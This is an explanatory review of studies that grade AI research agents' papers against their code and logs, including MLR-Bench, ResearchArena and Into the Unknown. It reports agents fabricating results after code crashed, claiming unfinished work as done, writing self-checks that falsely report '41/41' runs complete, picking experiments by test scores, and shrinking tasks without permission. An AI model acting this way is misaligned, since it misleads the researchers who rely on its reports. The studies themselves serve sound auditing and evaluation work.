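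The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 alone caused the failures, and it shows that getting an agent to use its whole budget isn't enough. But Kirgis and colleagues spent less time refining this scaffold than the first one, and they report no score from the original authors for the agent's paper. The shortage of money also partly explains the weak experiments, so more credit might have helped this agent, though it wouldn't have helped the two that left most of theirs unspent.

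More reasoning did help. In two earlier trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions with its reasoning turned off. It skimmed the literature and produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the authors. Kirgis's team then asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, to improve the scaffold using the logs from these trials. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The research agents made much the same mistake with their experiments.

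### What twelve collaborators expected

Before the main runs, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy predicted what would happen. They knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Eleven of them answered the forecasting questions about specific events in the runs.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The authors give at least a weak accept | Median chance 30% | No |
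| The agent takes shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| It gets stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected this | No |
| It cherry-picks results | 7 of 11 expected this | No |
| It misreports an experiment | 4 of 11 expected this | Only subagents did, and the main agent caught them |
| The paper has obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected this | Yes |

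As a group, the twelve forecasters were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Seven correctly expected creativity and judgment to be the main obstacle to a good paper. One person gave a 95% chance of acceptance and two gave 10% or less, so people who follow this field closely disagreed widely about what agents could do in June 2026.

The collaborators also gave a median 60% chance that an agent would meet a more moderate standard, such as giving a novel and defensible answer even if the paper itself was unacceptable. It isn't clear whether either agent did. The authors found a few minor results interesting but didn't think the agents had answered the questions.

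### How much two papers can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would write an acceptable paper. At that rate, an agent would fail two independent attempts with probability 0.7², or 49%, so two rejections are consistent with the forecast. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both attempts in one case out of four.

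The details of the failures are more informative than the count. Neither paper was close to acceptance, the same faults appeared in every run, and their causes can be traced in the logs. *Into the Unknown* (2026) adds some support from a larger sample. Scientists set conditions for follow-ups to their own papers, and none of the 135 papers that agents wrote met all the conditions.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have influenced their judgment. For example, in a side comment marked as unsuitable for the review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A good paper could miss that point and still answer the question. However, the criticisms in the formal reviews don't depend on preferring the human approach, since a circular measurement is a flaw in any approach.

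The study also had no human comparison. Nobody gave a doctoral student the same six days and budget, or graded the human papers on the same scale. The original authors had months and used far more GPU time, although the agents had to answer only one question from each paper. So the scores show that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but not how they compare with a person working for a week.

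The instructions may have encouraged one of the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, so an agent that found no working alarm had to turn its failures into a finding. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a human researcher would have backtracked much earlier, while there was still time to try something else. That seems right for the TabPFN run, where the agent gave up on its hypotheses on the first day.

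Members of the core team are known for thinking that AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves at a runaway pace soon, and they say this could have affected both the study's design and their reading of the logs. They included collaborators with other views and published the expert reviews. They also released the logs and the agent's paper for the personas project, but not for TabPFN, because the human paper was still unpublished. Outsiders can therefore fully check only the personas project.

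Finally, AI development may not depend much on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress comes from open-ended questions and how much from improving well-defined metrics, which agents already do fairly well. If most of it comes from improving metrics, agents could speed up the field considerably even if they never write a good NeurIPS paper.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

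Epoch AI has applied a similar idea to ordinary research work, giving models tasks that its own staff do and grading the results by the standards it applies to staff. In an early, informal version, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tried to hand over several tasks in early 2026, including analysing data and writing an article about the results. Claude Opus 4.5's article looked fine at first, but even after two rounds of comments from colleagues, it had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The researcher gave AI a 5% chance of managing this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029.

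The current version is more systematic. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored each result by the share of listed requirements it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%.

A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job, because it may have met the easier requirements, Hong and colleagues explain. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues also say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the models' results if an employee had submitted them.

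GPT-6 Astra made a mistake much like those in the shadow evaluations. In a pilot experiment testing other models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its numbers may all have been accurate, and rerunning the code would probably have given similar ones, but a person who knew how such experiments work would have seen that the set-up was at fault.

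*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a new round with six models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Such a large gap between models with similar benchmark results is a good reason to have people grade real work.

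The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a more serious problem than the lenient self-reviews in the shadow evaluations, because a model that can't recognise better work has little to guide its revisions.

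No model met the standard on any task, partly because of which tasks Epoch includes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always look unsolved. The tasks also come from one organisation with its own house style, so a model can lose points for a cluttered chart that another employer might accept.

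### How newer models change the picture

Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, is no longer among the strongest. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether AI agents have done freelance projects as well as paid professionals. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The projects are in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, so the results are only indirect evidence about research. They do show that newer models are improving on work that people grade, not only on automatic benchmarks.

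Epoch's results show a similar improvement. Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November, which is a large gain if the tasks and grading stayed the same. OpenAI's best model scored 65% both times. Since Fable 5.2 still relied on first attempts and reused ideas, the gain may have come mostly from better execution.

There are also signs of progress on the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues identified. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's August contest returned to ideas they had rejected earlier, which the TabPFN agent failed to do. But they had a clear numerical score they could use to see when an old idea had started to work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the writer Ethan Mollick had it do original academic research that was interesting and useful. An open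 problem in physics can demand much creativity, but someone has already stated the question. Mollick's trial is closer to a shadow evaluation, though it was informal and no panel of experts graded it.

In a pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5, its developer, Anthropic, judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to include Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in a follow-up on a larger set of papers. No results from the follow-up seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

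Testing Fable 5 may be difficult. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main runs because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that classifiers screened every prompt for several sensitive subjects, including AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, such as Claude Code, flagged prompts went automatically to Opus 4.8. A shadow evaluation of Fable 5 could therefore partly be another test of Opus 4.8, and the organisers would have to check a separate part of the log to find the switches.

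## Audits that compare AI-written papers with their code and logs

Kirgis and colleagues relied on the logs to clear their agents of misrepresenting experiments, because the papers alone couldn't have shown this. An expert who reads the personas paper can object that five traits are too few, but can't tell whether the agent ran the experiments on them. Other groups have since audited far more papers. In these audits, the auditor traces each claim in a paper back through the agent's artifacts (its result files, logs, data and code).

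Suppose a paper claims that a new method reaches 91% accuracy, averaged over five random seeds. The auditor looks for a results file with five scores that average 91%, then for logs of the five training runs that produced them, and then for the code those runs executed. The auditor then reads that code to check whether it implements the method in the paper and loads the right data. Any of these checks can fail. The results file may give 87%, or there may be logs for only two seeds. A script may have written the number 91 into the file without training anything. Or all five runs may have finished, but the code may leave out the step the paper presents as its main idea.

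These breaks differ a lot in seriousness, but someone with only the paper can't see any of them. Finding a break also doesn't establish its cause. The agent may have invented a number, or it may have updated a table without updating the sentence that quotes it.

### How crashed code became results in MLR-Bench

In MLR-Bench, agents think of an idea on a given theme, test it and write a paper. Chen and colleagues took its 201 tasks from workshops at leading machine-learning conferences, and reported in May 2025 that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. This often-quoted figure comes from only 10 tasks, mostly about trustworthy AI, which the researchers picked by hand to keep the experiments manageable. They had Claude Code attempt each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the tasks, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder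 data instead of a real experiment. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 44% to 97%.

According to the logs, the agent's experiment code crashed or depended on software that the agent couldn't get working. Even when instructed not to fabricate anything, the agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the problem, and the paper presented them as findings. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent put completeness ahead of correctness. The pipeline may have encouraged this, since the writing stage needed results to write about.

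Some of the invented numbers were easy to spot. One human reviewer noticed that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The AI judges found more cases because they also had the code, while the human reviewers mostly read the papers.

Chen and colleagues had two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare papers by MLR-Bench's own agent with papers by The AI Scientist-v2. The judges had the same papers and code but disagreed about which system did sounder work. Gemini's soundness scores averaged 2.0 out of 10 for MLR-Bench's agent and 5.0 for The AI Scientist-v2, while Claude's averaged 5.6 and 2.4.

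People then checked the evidence of fabrication that the AI judges had flagged. They confirmed invented results in more than half of each system's papers, and also methods that the paper described but the code didn't contain. Nearly all of The AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults. Because people checked only the flagged evidence, they could reject false alarms but were unlikely to find anything the judges had missed.

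Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 80% figure can't be applied to current agents. But it helped prompt record-keeping designs that tie each claim to its evidence, such as the one Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) describe in *YouRA*.

### Traps for two AI scientists

An agent can also run every experiment and still mislead, for example by reporting only the results that came out well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed tests to expose such faults and ran them on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the string is acceptable. The system has to build a program that learns the rule from examples.

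One trap tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches a method during its development. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 100% three times and 97% once.

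The agent hadn't looked at the test labels. In these runs it had used a small sample of the data or made up a new dataset, and the final paper sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, according to its logs to speed up training or prototyping. This is sensible while debugging, but it becomes misleading when the agent fails to switch back to the original data, and a reader of the paper would have no reason to suspect it.

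Another trap tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. The researchers took five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A careful researcher chooses by validation score, so the swap would not change their choice. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the bottom-ranked experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

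Both systems were therefore choosing partly based on the test data, which creates the same selection noise as picking the best result from many random seeds. The scaffold largely causes this problem, because it shows the test scores to the model that makes the choice. Hiding the scores until the end would be an easy fix.

The other two tests revealed more carelessness than dishonesty. In the first, the researchers offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and rigged the data to make one look better. Neither system favoured the better-looking measure, but the order of the instructions affected Agent Laboratory. When a particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs. In the second, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist-v2 chose more evenly until it could see the best existing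 score for each dataset. Then 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, up from 18%.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much logs and code help an auditor. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and used a Gemini model to identify the faulty ones. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, but the researchers had planted those leaks, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

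The auditor also raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. If 10 of 100 papers had a given fault, it would flag about eight of those 10 and 27 of the other 90. It could help a person decide where to look, but most of the papers it flagged would not have the fault.

### ResearchArena

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, made a similar comparison on complete papers. They built a simple scaffold called ResearchArena and gave three commercial agents 13 topics in computer science, from compilers to computer vision. Each agent wrote three papers on each topic, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored every paper from the text alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each one after that.

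| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

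Claude Code's score of 5.45 can't show that its papers are as good as the average human submission, because the reviewer that gave the score barely separates accepted papers from rejected ones. The same reviewer gave human submissions to ICLR 2025 a weighted average of 5.42, with 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart.

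Scores fell for all three agents once the reviewers had the artifacts. Some of the drop may come from the change of reviewer, since the Stanford tool did the first round and the agents did the second. No human papers went through the second round, and human code is often messy, so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped.

The human inspections are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues grouped the problems into three failure modes. The most serious is fabricated results, where the paper's numbers disagree with the output files or the paper describes parts of a method that are missing from the code. Kimi Code invented some results and reported baselines it had never run. Zhang and colleagues also put faulty references in this group, including real papers cited with wrong bibliographic details, so not every faulty reference is invented.

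Underpowered experiments are too small to support the claim, for instance because they use one small dataset or a single seed. In a plan/execution mismatch, the agent leaves out something it planned, such as a comparison with a baseline.

Codex's papers were inconsistent with their artifacts about one fifteenth as often as Kimi Code's, so it makes little sense to quote a single fabrication rate for "AI agents". Part of the difference is probably that Codex planned less and so had less to cover up. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per study and worked for 6.8 hours in total, while Kimi Code planned 13.2 and worked for only 4.1 hours. Codex often honestly called its papers pilot or feasibility studies, but 41% of them had too little evidence to be worth much.

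Claude Code planned an average of 10.6 experiments, took 13 hours and had the fewest underpowered papers, yet nearly a third of its papers didn't match their artifacts. Codex's score with artifacts went down slightly when it used more powerful hardware, H100s, to repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

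### 135 follow-ups to real papers

*Into the Unknown* (October 2026) is the largest of these audits and uses the newest models. Its researchers asked scientists, mostly at US national laboratories, how they would follow up 15 of their own papers. Each scientist described an unpublished direction in two or three sentences. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a detailed task and a rubric (a list of items for grading the result). The scientists then corrected both, making 112 edits in all. For example, two ambitious extensions became optional instead of required.

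Nine agents then wrote a paper on each direction. They had the original paper with its data and code, access to the internet and plenty of computing power. They had no time limit and could retry up to five times. Each paper had to pass three tests:

- **Integrity:** the paper reports honestly what the agent did and found.
- **Completeness:** the agent has delivered everything the task asked for, including records such as a plan dated before the experiments and a training log for each seed.
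- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success, for example that a new method is at least as accurate as the one it would replace.

None of the 135 papers passed all three tests, and 114 failed the integrity test. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete, but it didn't meet the scientist's conditions. The table compares the agents.

| Model | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every integrity item | Other rubric items passed |
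|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 0 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 0 | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 0 | 44% |

Many papers had several kinds of integrity failure. Ninety didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed that the agent had completed work it hadn't done. Fewer used held-out data during development (23) or misreported a baseline (15). Only two presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

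That last figure suggests that the crudest kind of fabrication is now uncommon, at least among leading models with working tools. Most failures seem to be inaccurate accounts of work that the agent at least partly did. These can still be serious, because a reader who relies on a wrong number or an experiment that was never run is misled even if the agent ran others.

Nearly all the papers failed on completeness, with a required file or record missing or inadequate in 128 of them. A missing log may prevent anyone from finding a scientific mistake, even though it isn't one itself. On sufficiency, 120 papers broke requirements about the method or protocol, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

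Most of the directions are in computational science, including plasma physics, quantum computing and materials simulation. The integrity results should carry over to machine learning fairly well, because in both fields the agent writes code, launches many runs, gathers the numbers and describes them. Some of the tasks also involve training neural networks, such as one that predicts the energy of a molecule. ResearchArena's inspectors found the same kinds of mismatch in computer science.

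The exact rates may not apply to machine-learning papers. Models have probably seen more machine-learning code than plasma simulation code, and an ordinary machine-learning paper doesn't come with as many commitments that it could fail to meet. The sufficiency results are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on what particular scientists wanted from their own fields.

### What strict grading does to the headline

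A paper passes a test only if it passes every item, so most papers can fail even when the failure rate per item is small. If each item passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, a paper with *n* items passes the test with probability *p*ⁿ. The item counts below are invented to show the effect.

| Items on the rubric | 98% pass rate per item | 90% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 1% |
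| 30 | 55% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% | almost 0% |

In practice, failures cluster. One missing training run may cause several items to fail together, so more papers pass than the formula predicts. GPT-6 Astra's result of 98% of items and 73% of papers is consistent with either a list of about 14 independent items or a longer list with clustered failures.

By the same arithmetic, the finding that none of the 135 papers met the scientist's conditions understates how close the best agents came. If the requirements other than integrity had 30 independent items, an agent that passes 84% of them, as GPT-6 Astra did, would pass all 30 in about one of every 200 papers, and each agent wrote only 15. The researchers therefore also counted papers that passed at least 90% of the items. By that looser standard, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's conditions in four of its 15 papers, and Claude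 Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in three each.

Even under looser grading, six of the nine agents had no paper that passed 90% of the integrity items. Strict grading can explain why a paper that misses only a few items fails, but these six agents failed about a third or more of the items on average.

### A judge that was also a contestant

The grader was an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, the model that also ranked first. It graded each paper four times, and an item had to pass at least three times to count as a pass. A model may favour writing like its own, and when grading it may overlook the same problems it overlooks when writing, such as a missing control experiment. GPT-6 Astra's 11 passes therefore deserve less confidence than the failures of other models.

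ResearchArena, in which people checked the artifacts, gives some outside support to the ranking in *Into the Unknown*. Its agent running on an OpenAI model also reported its own results much more accurately than the agents from Anthropic and Moonshot. ResearchArena tested older models, so its findings make the ranking more plausible but don't confirm it.

The researchers also compared the judge with the scientists. Each scientist read three anonymous papers, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had followed the proposed direction. It agreed with 83% of the weaknesses they would raise as reviewers that the rubric covered, and the figure for scientific quality and impact was 64%.

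Even a judge that failed almost everything would have agreed with the scientists most of the time, because they were mostly describing faults. Nobody asked the scientists to check the integrity verdicts, so the 114 failures rest on the AI judge's assessment. The comparison included no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't settle whether the judge showed favouritism.

In a trial of Claude Opus 5.5 as a second judge, it and GPT-6 Astra each graded the same 52 papers four times. Astra reached the same integrity decision all four times for 87% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69%. The verdict on any single paper is therefore a little uncertain, and even a verdict that a judge reaches every time can be wrong.

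The GPT-6 Astra judge may well have been too lenient. Woo and colleagues cite a test in which even top models found fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code. If the judge misses discrepancies at a similar rate, some of the 21 papers that passed should have failed. People could check this with fairly little effort by reviewing a random sample of the integrity verdicts, including both passes and failures.

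### "41/41" runs complete

To see how the papers went wrong, the researchers inspected the logs of 64 runs from seven of the nine agents. The runs didn't include any from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which had the two highest pass rates on integrity items, so the findings describe the weaker agents better than the strongest. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 search the logs for three behaviours they had chosen. Three people then checked all 192 of its labels, agreeing at once on 156 and settling the other 36 by discussion.

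The most common behaviour was lenient self-verification, which means accepting a weak check as proof that the work is done. It occurred in 58 of the 64 runs. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments scheduled them at only one setting, which left out four planned runs.

The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but this program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of the original plan. It reported "41/41" runs complete and nothing missing. All the scheduled runs had finished, but some planned experiments were missing from the schedule. The agent kept trusting this check in later reviews. Reading the output more carefully wouldn't have exposed the error, because the agent had told the program to count from the wrong list.

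GLM-5.3 made a cruder version of this mistake. It declared a paper finished after the paper passed "21/21" checks, one of which confirmed that the PDF had 11 pages. None of the checks detected that the method was in the wrong place. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided lenient self-verification in six of its 12 runs, and no other model avoided it in any run.

In 34 runs, the agents backtracked too little. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one data split but did worse than the baseline on the full dataset and on all three of the other materials tested. After much effort to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these shortfalls and wrote the paper instead of trying a different approach. The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations gave up in much the same way. The resulting paper may be honest, so this behaviour explains failures of sufficiency better than failures of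 integrity.

The third behaviour, found in 21 runs, was reducing the task without permission. One task required an image-processing experiment with 64 filters. GLM-5.3 described this as feasible on its machine but flagged the expected runtime of about 30 hours as a concern. Although nobody had set a deadline, it used 16 filters and fewer, smaller images, then treated success at that scale as meeting the requirement.

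The logs also show how a false claim of completed work can arise. GLM-5.3 needed four reference calculations for a quantum computing study. While the first was still running, the model wrote in a file that all four had run and that it had checked them against published data. The first calculation then failed. An agent that writes up its results before they arrive has to go back and correct the text, and over thousands of steps it may not.

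In their notes on several runs, the researchers point out that a gap in checking doesn't show that the reported runs were fictitious or that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### The clash with the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they read their agents' logs, which is hard to reconcile with the 114 failures among 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*. The choice of model can't explain the difference, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. All 15 papers that Opus 4.8 wrote for *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity. Every one had a mismatch with its code, 12 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and nine claimed work that the agent hadn't completed.

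Much of the conflict comes from differing definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that would trick a reviewer into giving a high score. The integrity test counts any false statement, whatever the motive and even if it doesn't make the paper more attractive, so a paper that passes the first standard can easily fail this one.

The TabPFN paper is probably an example. It describes one alarm in two contradictory ways, so at least one description can't have matched the code. Nobody would call that deception, but a strict judge could fail the paper for it, because one failed item is enough.

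The tasks also differed. The shadow evaluations gave an agent a question and a few rules, while the national-laboratory tasks specified the required methods, comparisons and records in detail. With more requirements, an agent has more chances to skip one and report it as done.

Instructions may explain some of the remaining difference. The main agents in the shadow evaluations were told to double-check their subagents' work, which may have kept some false results out of the papers. The tasks in the larger study included rules about honest reporting, and MLR-Bench's agent was explicitly told not to fabricate, but agents in both still made false claims. Telling an agent to recheck a result may work better than telling it to be honest, because rechecking is a specific task. No one has tested this directly, though, and two papers are too few to show that the instruction made the difference.

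Luck could explain part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. In the larger study, 60% of Opus 4.8's papers contained a false claim of completed work. At that rate, two papers would both be free of such claims 16% of the time. Contradicted numbers appeared in 80% of the papers, and at that rate the chance that two papers would both have none is only 4%.

For someone worried that agents set out to deceive the people they work for, the shadow evaluations are mildly reassuring, and the larger audit doesn't contradict them. The broader definition is more useful to anyone who wants to build on a number in an agent's paper, because a wrong number does the same damage whether or not the error was deliberate. The personas paper and its logs are public, so anyone could apply a similar integrity rubric to them and see how much of the disagreement remains.

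## Experiments on the value of human ideas and feedback

An audit can find faults in an agent's paper, but it can't show whether a person's help would have prevented them. To measure that, researchers have to vary the human contribution and keep everything else the same. This is hard because a person who comments on an agent's draft usually also lets the agent try again, and the second attempt might have been better even without the comments.

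### Human and AI ideas, both carried out by people

A Stanford team collected research ideas from experts and from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly for new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers rated the AI ideas higher. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the cleanest experiment so far, then tested whether that advantage would survive once somebody did the research.

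Forty-three recruited researchers carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Each participant picked preferred topics, received a random idea on one of them without knowing its source, and had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. The work took 103 hours on average. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know the sources either, rated the papers and code. The table shows the average ratings out of 10.

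| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower ratings, but this is weaker evidence because none of the final differences is statistically significant across only 43 projects. Some become significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but reviews of the same paper reflect the same strengths and faults, so treating each project as one data point is safer.

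Part of the explanation is that reviewers often assumed an untested idea would work. Some AI ideas also called for work that was too expensive to carry out. One idea, which excited reviewers, was to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer criticised the paper for it. Researchers replaced a proposed human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving those six out didn't change the result.

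This design separates the value of an idea from the skill of whoever carries it out. Nobody got a second attempt. People spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas, but the difference probably didn't matter much, since reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The more lasting finding is that experts' ratings of an untested idea were only weakly related to their ratings of the finished project. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared human papers that AI hadn't anticipated with AI proposals that didn't match anything researchers later published. Experts who didn't know the sources judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. But the human papers came from finished projects,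 which gives them an advantage over untested proposals.

### Telling early which experiments are worth running

If experts can't reliably pick good ideas in advance, agents might not be much worse at it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, an agent proposed five small follow-up experiments, each with a threshold the result had to pass. Before any of them ran, the agent estimated each experiment's chance of passing and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate coding agent then attempted all five, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU.

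The forecasts can be scored objectively, because rerunning the code determines whether the result passed, but the rankings have no such standard. Three AI auditors judged which experiments were sound and valuable, and two of them were also among the models under test. In a small check, the auditors caught eight of ten planted defects and raised no false alarms on the original versions, but there was no human baseline.

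Kanke measured the forecasts by their Brier score:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the agent gave, *o* is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of experiments. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for using the pass rate on the other papers as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the original paper and the five plans did about as well. The agents' own reading and searching hadn't measurably improved their forecasts, perhaps because the plans had to be detailed enough for another agent to follow.

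The agents' top choice was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment the agent had written down first was the auditors' favourite nearly as often, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

The agents' most common error was to start with obvious experiments. Of the experiments they wrote first, 61% were on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had compiled from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The agents then tended to rank the experiments in the order they had written them, and to favour ones that were likely to pass, even though a predictable result teaches little. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of.

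The forecasts partly measure how strictly an agent sets its thresholds. In one case, four agents tested the same claim, and the AI reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three passed, but the fourth failed because its agent required a difference of 8 percentage points instead of 5.

No people took part in *rTaste*, so it can't measure what human judgment would add, but it does give a rough idea of what extra work by the same model adds. Kanke also tested teams in which two copies of a model drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth chose the final five. Teams produced 0.7 more good experiments per set of five than single agents, but the confidence interval included zero, and the average cost rose from $15 to $24.

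Two other tests compare models' judgements with a human standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences could also be wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and Kanke summarises the finding as a strong bias towards approval.

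The models did much better in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared them with 24 experts on eight machine-learning problems that a program can score. The experts and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Everyone had 40 hours of GPU time. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much GPU time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

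This design does separate judgment from coding skill and extra computing time. The comparison also gave the human experts an advantage, because it used the best of at least two expert attempts on each problem but averaged the models' results over six runs. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick and reliable feedback. On such problems, the best model no longer seems to need a person to choose the next experiment. The agents in *rTaste* also had to choose the question, and they often settled for an obvious one.

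### Feedback between stages

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes one of the first systems tested both with and without human guidance. In autonomous mode, a person supplies a research question and the system does everything from the literature review to the report. In co-pilot mode, a person also checks the work after each stage and either approves it or sends it back with notes. Many later systems have copied this arrangement, but the paper's scores are mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date.

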